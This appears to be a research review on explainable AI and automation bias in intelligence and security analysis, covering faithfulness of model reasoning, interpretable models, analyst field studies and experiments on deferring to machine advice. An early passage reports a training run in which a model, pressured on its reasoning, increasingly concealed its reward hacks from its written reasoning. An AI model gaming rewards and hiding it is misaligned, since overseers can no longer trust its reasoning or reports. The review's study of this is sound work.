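A triage model that searches an agency's files receives most of its material through tools, much of it unprocessed. If the files include emails showing that a minister already blames a particular group, the model might lean towards blaming that group too, without recording that it had done so. How often this would happen is unknown, because the experiment concerned opinions, not evidence of threats.

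*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises work indicating that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model could not reach the answer without it. On easier questions, a model may reach an answer early and keep writing. Piecing together a supply route from nine reports probably requires the written steps. Triage more often involves deciding whether one report mentions explosives, which is probably one of the easier questions.

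Training can also make written reasons less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its results. Google was looking for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a good mark without doing the task properly. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model left 11.2 per cent of its hacks out of its reasoning at the start and 36.4 per cent at the end. Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. In a comparable run without visibility of the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure made the model mention its hacks less often.

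An agency could make the same mistake with good intentions by penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentioned a suspect's religion. The model might stop using religion, or it might keep using it without mentioning it, and the written reasons would look the same either way. Rerunning the report with the religion changed would be a better test of whether the model uses it.

Training may partly fix this problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the improvement carried over to kinds of prompt not used in training. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker, mixed results. Analysts can already use a model's written reasons to catch a gross error if it cites a leaked answer or the wrong town, but reasons with no visible error are much weaker evidence that the model made none.

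### Models that people can read directly

Cynthia Rudin, who builds rule-based alternatives to deep networks, argues that an explanation that matched a network in every case would be as complicated as the network itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends using models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points system, instead of trying to explain a network. She claims that these models often predict as well as complicated ones when the data come as a table of meaningful columns.

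For phone records, such a model might give one point each for frequent changes of SIM card, for receiving calls but never making them, and for overnight trips, and issue an alert when the total reaches three. The explanation would be the computation itself, so an analyst could see at once that a reporter had received a point because his job involves travelling overnight to meet sources.

Rudin's argument depends on the simple model performing as well as the complex one, which has to be tested on each task. In SKYNET, the NSA's simple first version raised about a hundred times as many false alarms as the random forest when both caught the same share of couriers. The comparison is not quite fair to Rudin, because the simple version used a crude method, measuring each phone's similarity to an average courier. A carefully built set of rules might have done far better, though with only seven couriers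 it would have been hard to tell whether it had.

| Intelligence data | Prospects for a model that people can read |
|---|---|
| Phone, travel, cargo and financial records | Good, where the columns have clear meanings and there are enough confirmed cases to compare it with a deep network |
| Reports and intercepted messages | Fair for narrow questions, such as whether a listed chemical appears; poor where the meaning depends on context |
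| Raw video, imagery and audio | Poor, because a single pixel or sound sample has no meaning by itself |

Image classifiers can be designed to show more of how they reach a result. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a classifier with a built-in map of the image patches it used, and the map changes substantially when the researchers randomise the weights. This is an improvement on a map added afterwards, but it shows only where the evidence is in the image, so the analyst still has to work out what the evidence was.

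For video, it may be more practical to divide the work. A deep network detects and tracks vehicles and people, and a short set of written rules determines what merits an alert, such as a stop of over three minutes, at night, within 100 metres of an earlier bomb. The analyst still can't see how the network recognises a truck, but she can check the label against the picture, and she can read the rules. She would lose any pattern that nobody had thought to write a rule for, and finding such patterns was one reason for using a deep network.

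## Do explanations help working analysts judge alerts?

A heat map that correctly highlights the verge is useful only if the analyst looks at it, understands it and makes a better decision because of it. She might like having an explanation, trust the system more, finish with the alert sooner, or notice that the alert is wrong. An explanation can have some of these effects without the others. For example, she could find the heat map clear, trust the network more and close the case in two minutes, but still report a bomb where two men had mended a water pipe.

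There is good evidence that analysts like some kinds of explanation, and weaker evidence that explanations raise their trust. Results on speed are mixed, and in the most realistic experiment explanations slowed people down. Few researchers have measured whether explanations help analysts catch more wrong alerts. Three experiments compared people's decisions with known answers, and only one, a small simulation, found a clear gain.

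Most of the participants worked in cyber security or fraud detection, where researchers can get access more easily than in secret agencies. In a security operations centre, analysts watch for attacks on an organisation's computers. Software alerts them to suspicious logins, files and network traffic, and they decide which alerts to investigate. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day per centre, of which staff ignore 62 per cent.

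### What analysts ask for

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 people who worked in such centres and interviewed 24, some of whom also judged sample explanations written by a language model. The interviewees wanted a short summary first, then the evidence of an attack (such as a known malicious web domain) and the recommended next step. They rarely mentioned using the kind of chart that SHAP and LIME produce, which shows how much each feature contributed to a score. One interviewee reported ignoring long explanations when sorting alerts.

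The interviewees also asked for context, such as whether a user had opened a certain file at that hour before, or how one alert related to three others. Their needs varied with their jobs. First-tier analysts, who sort incoming alerts, wanted explanations they could read in seconds. Third-tier analysts, who hunt for hidden intruders, wanted details of the model itself. Only four of the 24 interviewees worked at that level, however.

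Much of what these analysts call explanation is additional evidence about the case. For the pickup clip, an example would be a note that someone had dug at the same spot last week and that the roads department had no crew out. The analyst could check both facts, and they would help her judge the alert. But they wouldn't explain why the network gave the clip 0.87, and the network might not have used either of them. If the software selected only facts that supported the alert, it could make a false alert more convincing.

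In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten staff of security operations centres to compare two alerts about reconnaissance, in which an attacker probes a network for weak points. One alert came from a handwritten rule that fires when a single address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The other came from a small neural network, and participants saw it both without an explanation and with the three features that SHAP or LIME ranked highest.

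The participants found the rule easy to understand but rigid. They did not think either alert would be quicker to analyse. Many also wanted to understand the model as a whole, which surprised the researchers, who had planned to hide such details from analysts.

One participant valued SHAP and LIME because they showed features "I never would have thought of checking". This could help if the features are signs of an attack. But if they are shortcuts, like the drone watermark, an analyst who has never considered them can't use experience to recognize the problem. The Oslo interviews could not show which was the case, because the researchers asked for opinions and did not measure how well anyone judged alerts.

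The participants also wanted an alert to show what had triggered it and to lead to some action. They wanted to know where the sensor was and how often the same model had been right before, and to see a similar example. An agency could supply most of this without any progress in interpreting neural networks.

Work on national security has reached similar conclusions. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the Turing Institute found that technical explanations tend to focus on mathematics and that much depends on the analyst's expertise. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021) adds that analysts need to inspect and verify a system's goals and constraints, as well as receive explanations of its outputs. This would have helped the carrier crew described below.

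### The time an explanation takes

People may say they want explanations and then not open them. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States added an explanation tool to a working security team's software and recorded what the team's 11 analysts clicked on. A classifier checked PDF files and macros (small programs inside documents) for malicious code. For each file, the new tool used SHAP to rank the ten features that had most influenced the classifier's result.

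Over 79 days the classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, and the analysts promoted 17 of them to "events" for closer investigation. Before the new explanation tool arrived, they opened an older explanation in two of nine events, and afterwards they opened the new one in two of eight. In one event an analyst disagreed with the classifier, but nobody had opened the explanation.

Part of the reason was that the tool sat inside a folding menu in a separate program, and some analysts had missed the training session. But the researchers also concluded that they had misunderstood the analysts' job. Several detection systems checked the same files and often contradicted one another. An analyst could usually judge a file faster by examining it than by studying why one of those systems had flagged it. The three people who maintained the classifier had more use for explanations, because their work included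 finding its mistakes and retraining it.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues write that the tool did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions. This is hard to conclude from their data, because they recorded whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether either was right. They also examined only the 17 promoted events. Analysts may have used explanations to dismiss some of the other 2,817 alerts, where a tool for spotting false alarms would be most useful.

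Explanations can also shift analysts' work from handling many cases to interpreting each one. Raghvendra Singh, a doctoral researcher, interviewed 32 professionals, including threat intelligence analysts and heads of information security. According to the University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, he found that AI tools left analysts with fewer cases, but each came with dense explanations, confidence scores and trails of evidence. Singh calls the effort of working through this material "explanation load". The university's account, which AI wrote and staff edited, gives no measurements of that effort, so the idea is better supported as a description of the interviewees' experience than as an estimate of how much work explanations add.

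Checking the 10,089 alerts in the earlier example would take 841 hours at five minutes each. If analysts also spent one minute reading an explanation for each alert, that would add 168 hours, or about four working weeks. The explanations would save time only if they cut more than a minute from the average check.

Rastogi and colleagues report a small simulation in which analysts sorted ten alerts. The average time was 4.1 minutes with basic explanations and 3.3 minutes with explanations adapted to the analyst's role. This suggests that a better layout saves time, but it doesn't show that having an explanation is faster than having none, because both groups had one.

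Another reason Singh's interviewees read explanations was that they might later have to defend a decision to regulators, lawyers or auditors. An analyst who briefs a minister has much the same need. But an explanation, particularly an unfaithful one, can make a decision easier to defend without making it more likely to be right.

### Why intelligence professionals gain or lose trust

In *Trustable AI*, Dorton and Harper collected nine stories from naval intelligence about events that made someone gain or lose trust in an AI tool. How well people could understand the tool was a factor in eight of the nine, including all five about losing trust.

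In one incident on an aircraft carrier off the coast of Virginia, a junior sailor reported a dangerous aerial threat while the supervisor was away for a few minutes, and the officer in charge nearly sent the ship to battle stations. The officer realised from the carrier's position, the distance and other intelligence that the threat could not be there. The software was set to label every contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out, and the sailor did not know this. The team needed almost half the deployment to regain the officer's trust.

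The sailor needed one sentence about how the software was set up, which somebody could have put in the training or on the screen. In Müller's terms, the opacity was shallow, because the people responsible for the system already knew this. The officer caught the mistake by comparing the alert with other evidence, without an explanation of how the software had produced it.

In another story, a collector of signals intelligence had well-founded trust in a system. The collector had learned that it was good at pointing out signals a person might have missed, but weaker at identifying what they were, and so used it to find leads without relying on its labels. Matheny's analysts had wanted this kind of knowledge when they asked how a system might be wrong.

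In their full study, *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) found that explainability and performance were the most prominent factors in trust. They analyzed 30 incidents recalled by people from across the US military and intelligence agencies. Such memories are good evidence of what matters to these professionals, but they cannot show whether the trust was deserved or whether understanding a tool helped anyone catch its errors.

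Some of the reasons for trust had little to do with explanations of individual outputs. *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022) found 27 instances in the same incidents where other people's dealings with a system affected the participant's trust. Ten concerned whether users or subject experts had helped to develop the system, and seven concerned the people who supplied or labelled its data. One participant lost trust because the analysts labelling the training data could not answer "I don't know" or record how confident they were. A list of the network's most important features would not have revealed that problem.

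In four cases, people outside the system confirmed or disputed its output, and participants trusted the system more when independent sources agreed with it. In two others, participants lost trust because colleagues had come to depend on the AI and could no longer recognise its mistakes. Explanations may be least useful to such colleagues, who lack the knowledge to spot errors in an explanation.

In interviews by Rastogi and colleagues, people expressed more trust as explanations went from none to moderate, but less when explanations became long or technical. The researchers sorted interview statements by the amount of detail under discussion and the trust the speaker expressed, on a scale of one to five. They did not measure how people behaved at each level of detail.

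The interviewees also said they would accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and well supported. This is worrying because a plausible explanation could make analysts less careful with a system that needs closer checking.

Measures of "calibrated" trust need similar caution. In the simulation by Rastogi and colleagues, analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82 per cent of the time with the adapted explanations and 64 per cent with the basic ones. But a model can be confident and wrong, so an analyst who fully shared the network's confidence in the pickup alert would score perfectly on this measure even if the alert was wrong and the men were mending a pipe.

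### Decisions checked against known answers

Fraud detection has many past cases with known outcomes, which intelligence usually lacks. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment in which three professional fraud analysts judged real purchases from an online shop. The shop's random forest had scored all of these purchases as uncertain. The analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, then the details with the score, and finally both with an explanation listing the six most influential features.

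The analysts were right 62 per cent of the time with the details alone, 51 per cent when they also saw the score, and 57 to 60 per cent with the score and explanations. The difference between the score alone and the score with explanations was not statistically significant, so the explanations may not have helped. The researchers had also selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent, when the real share among those the shop sent for review was 15 per cent. The analysts approved most of the purchases, probably because they were used to most of them being legitimate.

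In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts, the real share of fraud and 500 purchases in each condition. This time the analysts could pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they would at work. The researchers added two conditions to test whether the content of an explanation mattered. In one, the explanations listed features chosen at random, and in the other they listed irrelevant features, such as the seconds on the time stamp.

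The researchers did not rely on accuracy, because an analyst who approved everything would have been right 85 per cent of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition. They estimated how much of the possible revenue the analysts' mistakes would cost:

regret = (0.8 × value of honest purchases blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all honest purchases)

Wrongly blocking a $100 purchase costs $80, because the customer may not try again and may shop elsewhere in future. Approving a $100 fraud costs $300, which includes penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. The 4 in the lower part represents the sale itself plus three times its value in expected future business.

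| What the analysts saw | Regret | Average time | Frauds caught | Honest purchases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 s | 49% | 19% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 49% | 12% |
| Score with SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 38% | 11% |
| Score with TreeInterpreter, a similar tool | 10.0% | 66 s | 41% | 12% |
| Score with LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 39% | 8% |
| Score with random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 39% | 10% |
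| Score with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 30% | 10% |

The score made the analysts faster, partly because they sent fewer cases to a senior colleague. Adding real explanations slowed them again and did not significantly change regret, the share of frauds caught, or the share of legitimate purchases blocked. Random and irrelevant features did about as well as the real explanations.

In the table, the share of frauds that analysts caught fell from 49 to 39 per cent when they had explanations. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the difference is roughly eight cases and could easily be chance. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from explanations. Of the explanations, the analysts saw SHAP first and the random and irrelevant features last, so practice may have affected the comparison.

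The experiment also shows why "catching wrong alerts" needs two measurements. An analyst who approves more purchases clears more false alarms but also lets through more frauds, just as raising a network's threshold would. An explanation improves her judgement only if it makes her better at telling frauds from honest purchases.

The analysts became more confident even though their decisions did not improve. They said they were sure of 24 per cent of their decisions with the score alone and 36 per cent with LIME, which had the highest regret. In the earlier experiment, the same three people had rated LIME less helpful than the other two tools for deciding quickly. They gave random and irrelevant explanations much lower marks, so they could recognise a poor explanation, but this did not noticeably change their decisions or lead them to ask for more help.

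*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) reports a more favourable result. Rajhans, an engineering manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested a "copilot", an AI assistant that recommends how to treat an alert. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four for each of four explanation styles. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand.

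| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time | Workload (0–100) | First judgement changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence bar with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 23% |

Every condition included an explanation, but the confidence bar is close to a bare score, so the gain from 65 to 82 per cent is the best evidence so far that explanations can help people judge security alerts. The counterfactual display is also promising because participants could adjust some details of an alert with sliders and see how the recommendation would change. This took more effort, but it let them test the system's logic instead of just reading about it.

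The experiment does not show how often participants caught the copilot's mistakes. Rajhans does not separate cases where the recommendation was right from cases where it was wrong, so participants may have improved mainly by accepting more good advice. They may also have changed some correct judgements to wrong ones. Some novices accepted the written reasons uncritically, which suggests that this happened at least occasionally.

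Each style accounts for only 96 decisions, so the gain of 17 percentage points is about 16 decisions. The copilot followed a fixed template of rules, so its logic was probably much easier to explain than that of a network trained on video. Rajhans recommends larger studies in working security centres before anyone generalises from the results.

The fraud and copilot experiments measured correct decisions, but none isolated the cases in which the system was wrong and tested whether an explanation helped people reject its advice. Such a test would need a condition in which people saw the score without an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier study of five anaesthetists for lacking this condition. The anaesthetists detected risks better with a model and SHAP together, but the study did not test whether the model alone would have helped them as much.

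### From security centres to intelligence agencies

Some of these findings should also apply to intelligence work. Intelligence analysts, like security analysts, face long queues and rare threats, and they usually have other evidence to consult. Reading an explanation takes time in both jobs. An imagery analyst who can replay the clip may have as little reason to open a heat map as the security analysts had to open their tool.

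The content of the explanations applies less well to neural networks that analyse video. SHAP can show a security analyst that "invalid user" or a particular internet address raised a score, and she knows what these terms mean, but a heat map of the pickup clip only highlights a patch of verge. The fraud studies explained a random forest, and the Sandia study used a version of SHAP for decision trees. Only the Oslo interviews used explanations of a neural network trained to detect attacks, and its input was named columns of data, not video.

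Errors in intelligence are also harder to undo and to weigh than errors in fraud detection. A commander cannot reverse a strike, and officials may disagree about how to weigh missed bombs against wrongful arrests. A shop can apologise to a customer whose purchase it wrongly blocked and calculate what its errors cost. Even if explanations reliably improved fraud detection, that would not show whether they make intelligence analysts cautious enough for decisions about force.

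*To Know What You Do Not Know* (van Gerwen, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) describes an analyst who receives findings from two colleagues whose sources are kept secret from her. If both colleagues relied on the same informant, she may count his report twice, much as the criminality index would count a copied advertisement more than once. An explanation of the network's score would not reveal this double counting unless it also showed where the evidence came from.

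Van Gerwen and colleagues want systems to record uncertainty in a form that software can process and people can understand. The record would cover errors in observation, ambiguous reports and doubts about a source's credibility, and would pass from one analyst to the next even when the source remained hidden. Oversight bodies would also need enough information to judge whether surveillance or an arrest was proportionate. This proposal describes what explanations should provide and has not been tested as a system.

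They give two examples of why accuracy alone may not make an output useful. One system predicted crime in Washington, DC, accurately, but its danger zone covered the whole downtown pedestrian area, so police could do little with the prediction. In Iraq, officers planning searches for roadside bombs found less accurate systems more useful when they came with information about uncertainty. Some of these systems were right about 30 per cent of the time. The comparison again concerns how useful officers considered the systems, not how many bombs they found.

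Testing explanations in real intelligence work is difficult because the usual experimental methods are designed for inputs that are complete, correct and from known sources. An agency could still run a test on old cases whose outcomes it eventually learned. It could give some analysts only the alert and score, and others an explanation as well, then count the false alerts each group rejected and the real threats each group missed. Such a test would mostly include cases that someone had investigated thoroughly, so its results might not hold for the many alerts that nobody ever resolved.

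## How often do people accept a wrong threat identification?

In several studies, people identified a target, saw a machine's answer that might be wrong, and then made a final choice. The results vary widely. Army cadets who could check the advice against a picture followed it in about 8 per cent of the rounds where it was wrong. Members of the public who had to rely on memory changed their answer in 67 per cent of cases where a machine contradicted them at random.

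The experiments measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong alert, and errors of omission, in which someone does nothing because no alert came. The opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

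### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants first practised on five pictures and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. Some of the aircraft's identifying features were partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, after answering, participants received a recommendation described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

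People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was random, so it contradicted about half of their answers. If people changed their answer only when the advice contradicted it, they did so in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

Giving way is not always a mistake. Suppose a person is right with probability p and a machine with probability q, their errors are unrelated, and both answers are equally common. When they disagree, the chance that the machine is right is

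q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

This is more than one half whenever q is greater than p. Horowitz and Kahn's participants got only 53 per cent of the practice pictures right, little better than guessing. If someone that accurate changes an answer to match random advice, their chance of being right falls only from 53 to 47 per cent. For an analyst who is right 90 per cent of the time, it would fall to 10 per cent.

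Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on an index that combined their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and practical experience. Those at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent in the middle and fell to 16 per cent at the top. The researchers interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

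The curve counts all changes of answer, including those that corrected a mistake, so it shows how much people relied on the machine but not whether that reliance was misplaced. The top of the curve also represents only the 25 people of the 9,000 who answered both knowledge questions correctly. The evidence that knowledge helped is more direct for people who had done badly in practice. When AI advice led them to switch between a right and a wrong answer, the share of switches to the right answer rose with AI background from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

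### The same test with cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Their main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features.

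When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of rounds and the public in 18.2 per cent. The article also gives lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but these are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' advantage, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they took the test three years after the public did. They were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice pictures right against the public's 52 per cent. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. However, background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, though it probably would have if lessons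 about AI had made the difference.

### Deciding whether to fire

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a task that was harder to check. Participants played the operator of an armed drone and saw photographs of children and of the damage from a drone strike, meant to make them take the decisions seriously. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They were then shown one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had.

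A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants answered again and decided whether to launch a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

| | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
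| Decisions about the missile reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The loss of accuracy over the whole task was about half what the table suggests, because people almost always kept an answer that matched the robot's. Still, the robot's advice contained no information, so participants would have done better to ignore it.

Participants had little chance of discovering this. Nobody told them which answers were right, so their only clue was how often the robot disagreed. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time should expect a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time to disagree in 0.72 × 0.1 + 0.28 × 0.9 = 32 per cent of trials, or about four in 12. Participants saw six disagreements, and it would be unfair to blame them for missing the difference. Holbrook and colleagues are right to call the result overtrust, but it shows how much people trust an unfamiliar machine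 by default, not that they stick with one they know to be bad.

People were more likely to reverse their answer to agree with the machine if they had been unsure. The students who reversed their answer had rated their confidence in it at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Reversing did not make the students more confident. In real use, an analyst who reversed her answer with so little confidence might pass on the machine's answer without much belief in it, and her report would look like a second opinion.

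The robot's appearance hardly mattered. In the online experiment, people changed their minds in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain device that displayed its answer in a text box, which is closer to how most analysts' alerts look.

### Trained personnel and sonar scans

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 36 active-duty US military personnel who were formally trained to search sonar scans of the sea floor for threats and did so as part of their job. The researchers inserted artificial targets into real scans from practice missions. In most sessions, software drew a dashed circle around objects that might be the main type of target, and participants had to accept or reject each circle. Like the software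 in operational use, it missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. The participants stayed awake for 24 hours and did the task four times.

| | No circles, rested | Circles, rested | Circles, after midnight | Circles, next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| False circles accepted | – | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct circles rejected | – | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
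| Average time | 89 min | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |

Rested participants accepted about a quarter of the software's false circles and rejected about a fifth of the correct ones. They found no more targets with the software's help than without it. The software's error rates are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the participants used it sensibly or the circles were too inaccurate to be useful.

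Tiredness did not clearly change how often the operators accepted false circles. But by the next morning they were more confident in their false alarms, at 2.5 on a five-point scale against 2.1 when rested, and their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. Commanders use these confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate. The experiment cannot show whether the circles kept tired operators from missing targets, because nobody did the task without the circles while tired.

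### Why wrong advice gets through

Some people accept a wrong alert because they do not check it. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of this at Sandia National Laboratories, which used a deliberately abstract search task. Each picture contained ten letters, and participants judged whether one was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. A simulated detector drew a box around any letter it classified as a T. Participants could catch a false box just by looking at the letter inside.

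Most people checked the detector's boxes. But in groups of about 30 where every detector error was a false box, five participants accepted all or nearly all of the false boxes when the detector was 70 per cent accurate, and 11 did so when it was 90 per cent accurate. People accepted false boxes faster than they rejected them, which suggests that those who accepted them had skipped the check.

People made more errors on targets that the detector had missed. People working without a detector found about 74 per cent of the Ts. People with a detector found fewer than 70 per cent of the Ts it had failed to box, whether its overall accuracy was 50 or 95 per cent. This comparison probably understates the harm, because the group with the detector were online workers with a better record. In a later experiment, people spent about as long on the unboxed Ts they failed to find as on those they found,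 so they seem to have searched, but not well enough.

A long run of correct alerts can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more errors of this kind when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Matzen and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same effect. In one experiment, people caught fewer false boxes when the detector was 95 per cent accurate than when it was 50 per cent accurate, but each person in the first group saw only two pictures with false boxes. In the next experiment, which had groups with only one type of error, the effect of accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

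Among people who used the version of the detector that was right half the time, those who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67 per cent of the pictures where it was wrong, compared with 85 per cent for those who estimated its accuracy correctly.

Time pressure is a plausible reason people accept wrong identifications, but these experiments do not isolate its effect. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answer about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds, which had both shorter times and better-hidden aircraft. Holbrook and colleagues let people take as long as they liked, and most still deferred. More time would not have helped them much, because there was nothing left on the screen to examine.

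### Rejecting advice that is right

The sonar operators rejected about one correct circle in five, and each rejection could have left a threat on the sea floor. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes a similar pattern in five earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock, in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. People did better with advice from a simulated algorithm that was more than 90 per cent accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone, because they overturned some of its correct decisions and failed to correct its mistakes.

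Kahn and colleagues report a much higher rate of rejection, with both cadets and members of the public rejecting correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is probably misleading, because the number of rounds used to calculate it matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, not only those where the advice contradicted the participant. A cadet who was already right and kept her answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. The advice was right in only about half of the rounds, so 45 per cent is also close to the highest possible figure.

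People may reject good advice partly because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to one's first answer. Participants who have just answered "enemy" may look for reasons to stand by it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft experiments cannot distinguish anchoring from distrust of the machine or from participants' well-founded confidence in their first answer.

False alarms are another reason. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment by Dixon and Wickens with simulated drones, in which people responded to alerts more slowly and less accurately when many were false. They also cite work by Madhavan and colleagues, who found that people lost trust in a machine that made mistakes on easy targets, even if it was perfect on difficult ones. An analyst who has seen the network flag an obvious cow as a vehicle may later ignore it when it could help her identify a blurred shape.

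People may also be warier of machines on moral questions than on factual ones. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on a military dilemma, several participants said they did not trust a computer's morals, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But they were only reporting their trust, and Holbrook and colleagues' participants also had good reason to think they were making their own decisions.

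### What might reduce the errors

A common proposal is to require analysts to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The aircraft and drone experiments all did this, and people still gave up their answers, more than half the time in the drone experiments. None of the experiments had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether the rule makes people less likely to accept a wrong identification. The rule does at least leave a record of what the analyst thought before seeing the alert.

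Telling people that a system was well tested had a small effect on the general public and a larger one on the cadets. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, members of the public changed their answer about 1.7 percentage points more often when told the AI had "undergone extensive testing and training" than when told it was still in testing. The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. Both advisers gave the cadets random advice, so the description was unrelated to accuracy. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, meaning trust that matches a system's reliability, but it would help them only where such descriptions are true.

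A warning attached to the individual case may be more useful than a general one. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* compared two image classifiers that were both right 80 per cent of the time, one of which was better at estimating when it was likely to be wrong. In the first round of the experiment, people working with that classifier were better at judging when to rely on it, and the team's results improved. They also reported about 34 per cent more trust. Only eight people took part in each of the two rounds, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

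Matzen and colleagues varied which type of picture they told people was most important to get right. This made little difference to how many false boxes people caught. But people who were told that the pictures without a T mattered most found more of the Ts that the detector had missed, presumably because they searched the unboxed pictures harder. This suggests that an agency could ask analysts to search some of the footage that produced no alert, as well as to be careful with the alerts.

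The evidence on training comes from comparing cadets with the public. The two groups differed by about 10 percentage points, which training may or may not explain. Holbrook and colleagues also suggest making people deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They tested neither idea, but they cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, although the task was planning healthy meals.

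### From the laboratory to the analyst's desk

The researchers knew the right answer to every one of these tasks, and most tasks had only two possible answers. An analyst can't always establish whether a gathering was suspicious, even afterwards. She also doesn't usually have to decide from one glance at a picture. She can replay the clip, search the archive or ask a colleague, which might help her catch more of the machine's mistakes, but might also help her talk herself into agreeing with it. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats.

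The advice was also just a circle, a box or a bare answer, whereas a language model can give a page of reasons. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that the models generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses. The warning is reasonable, but an experiment with one-word advice about aircraft can't show how large the effect would be.

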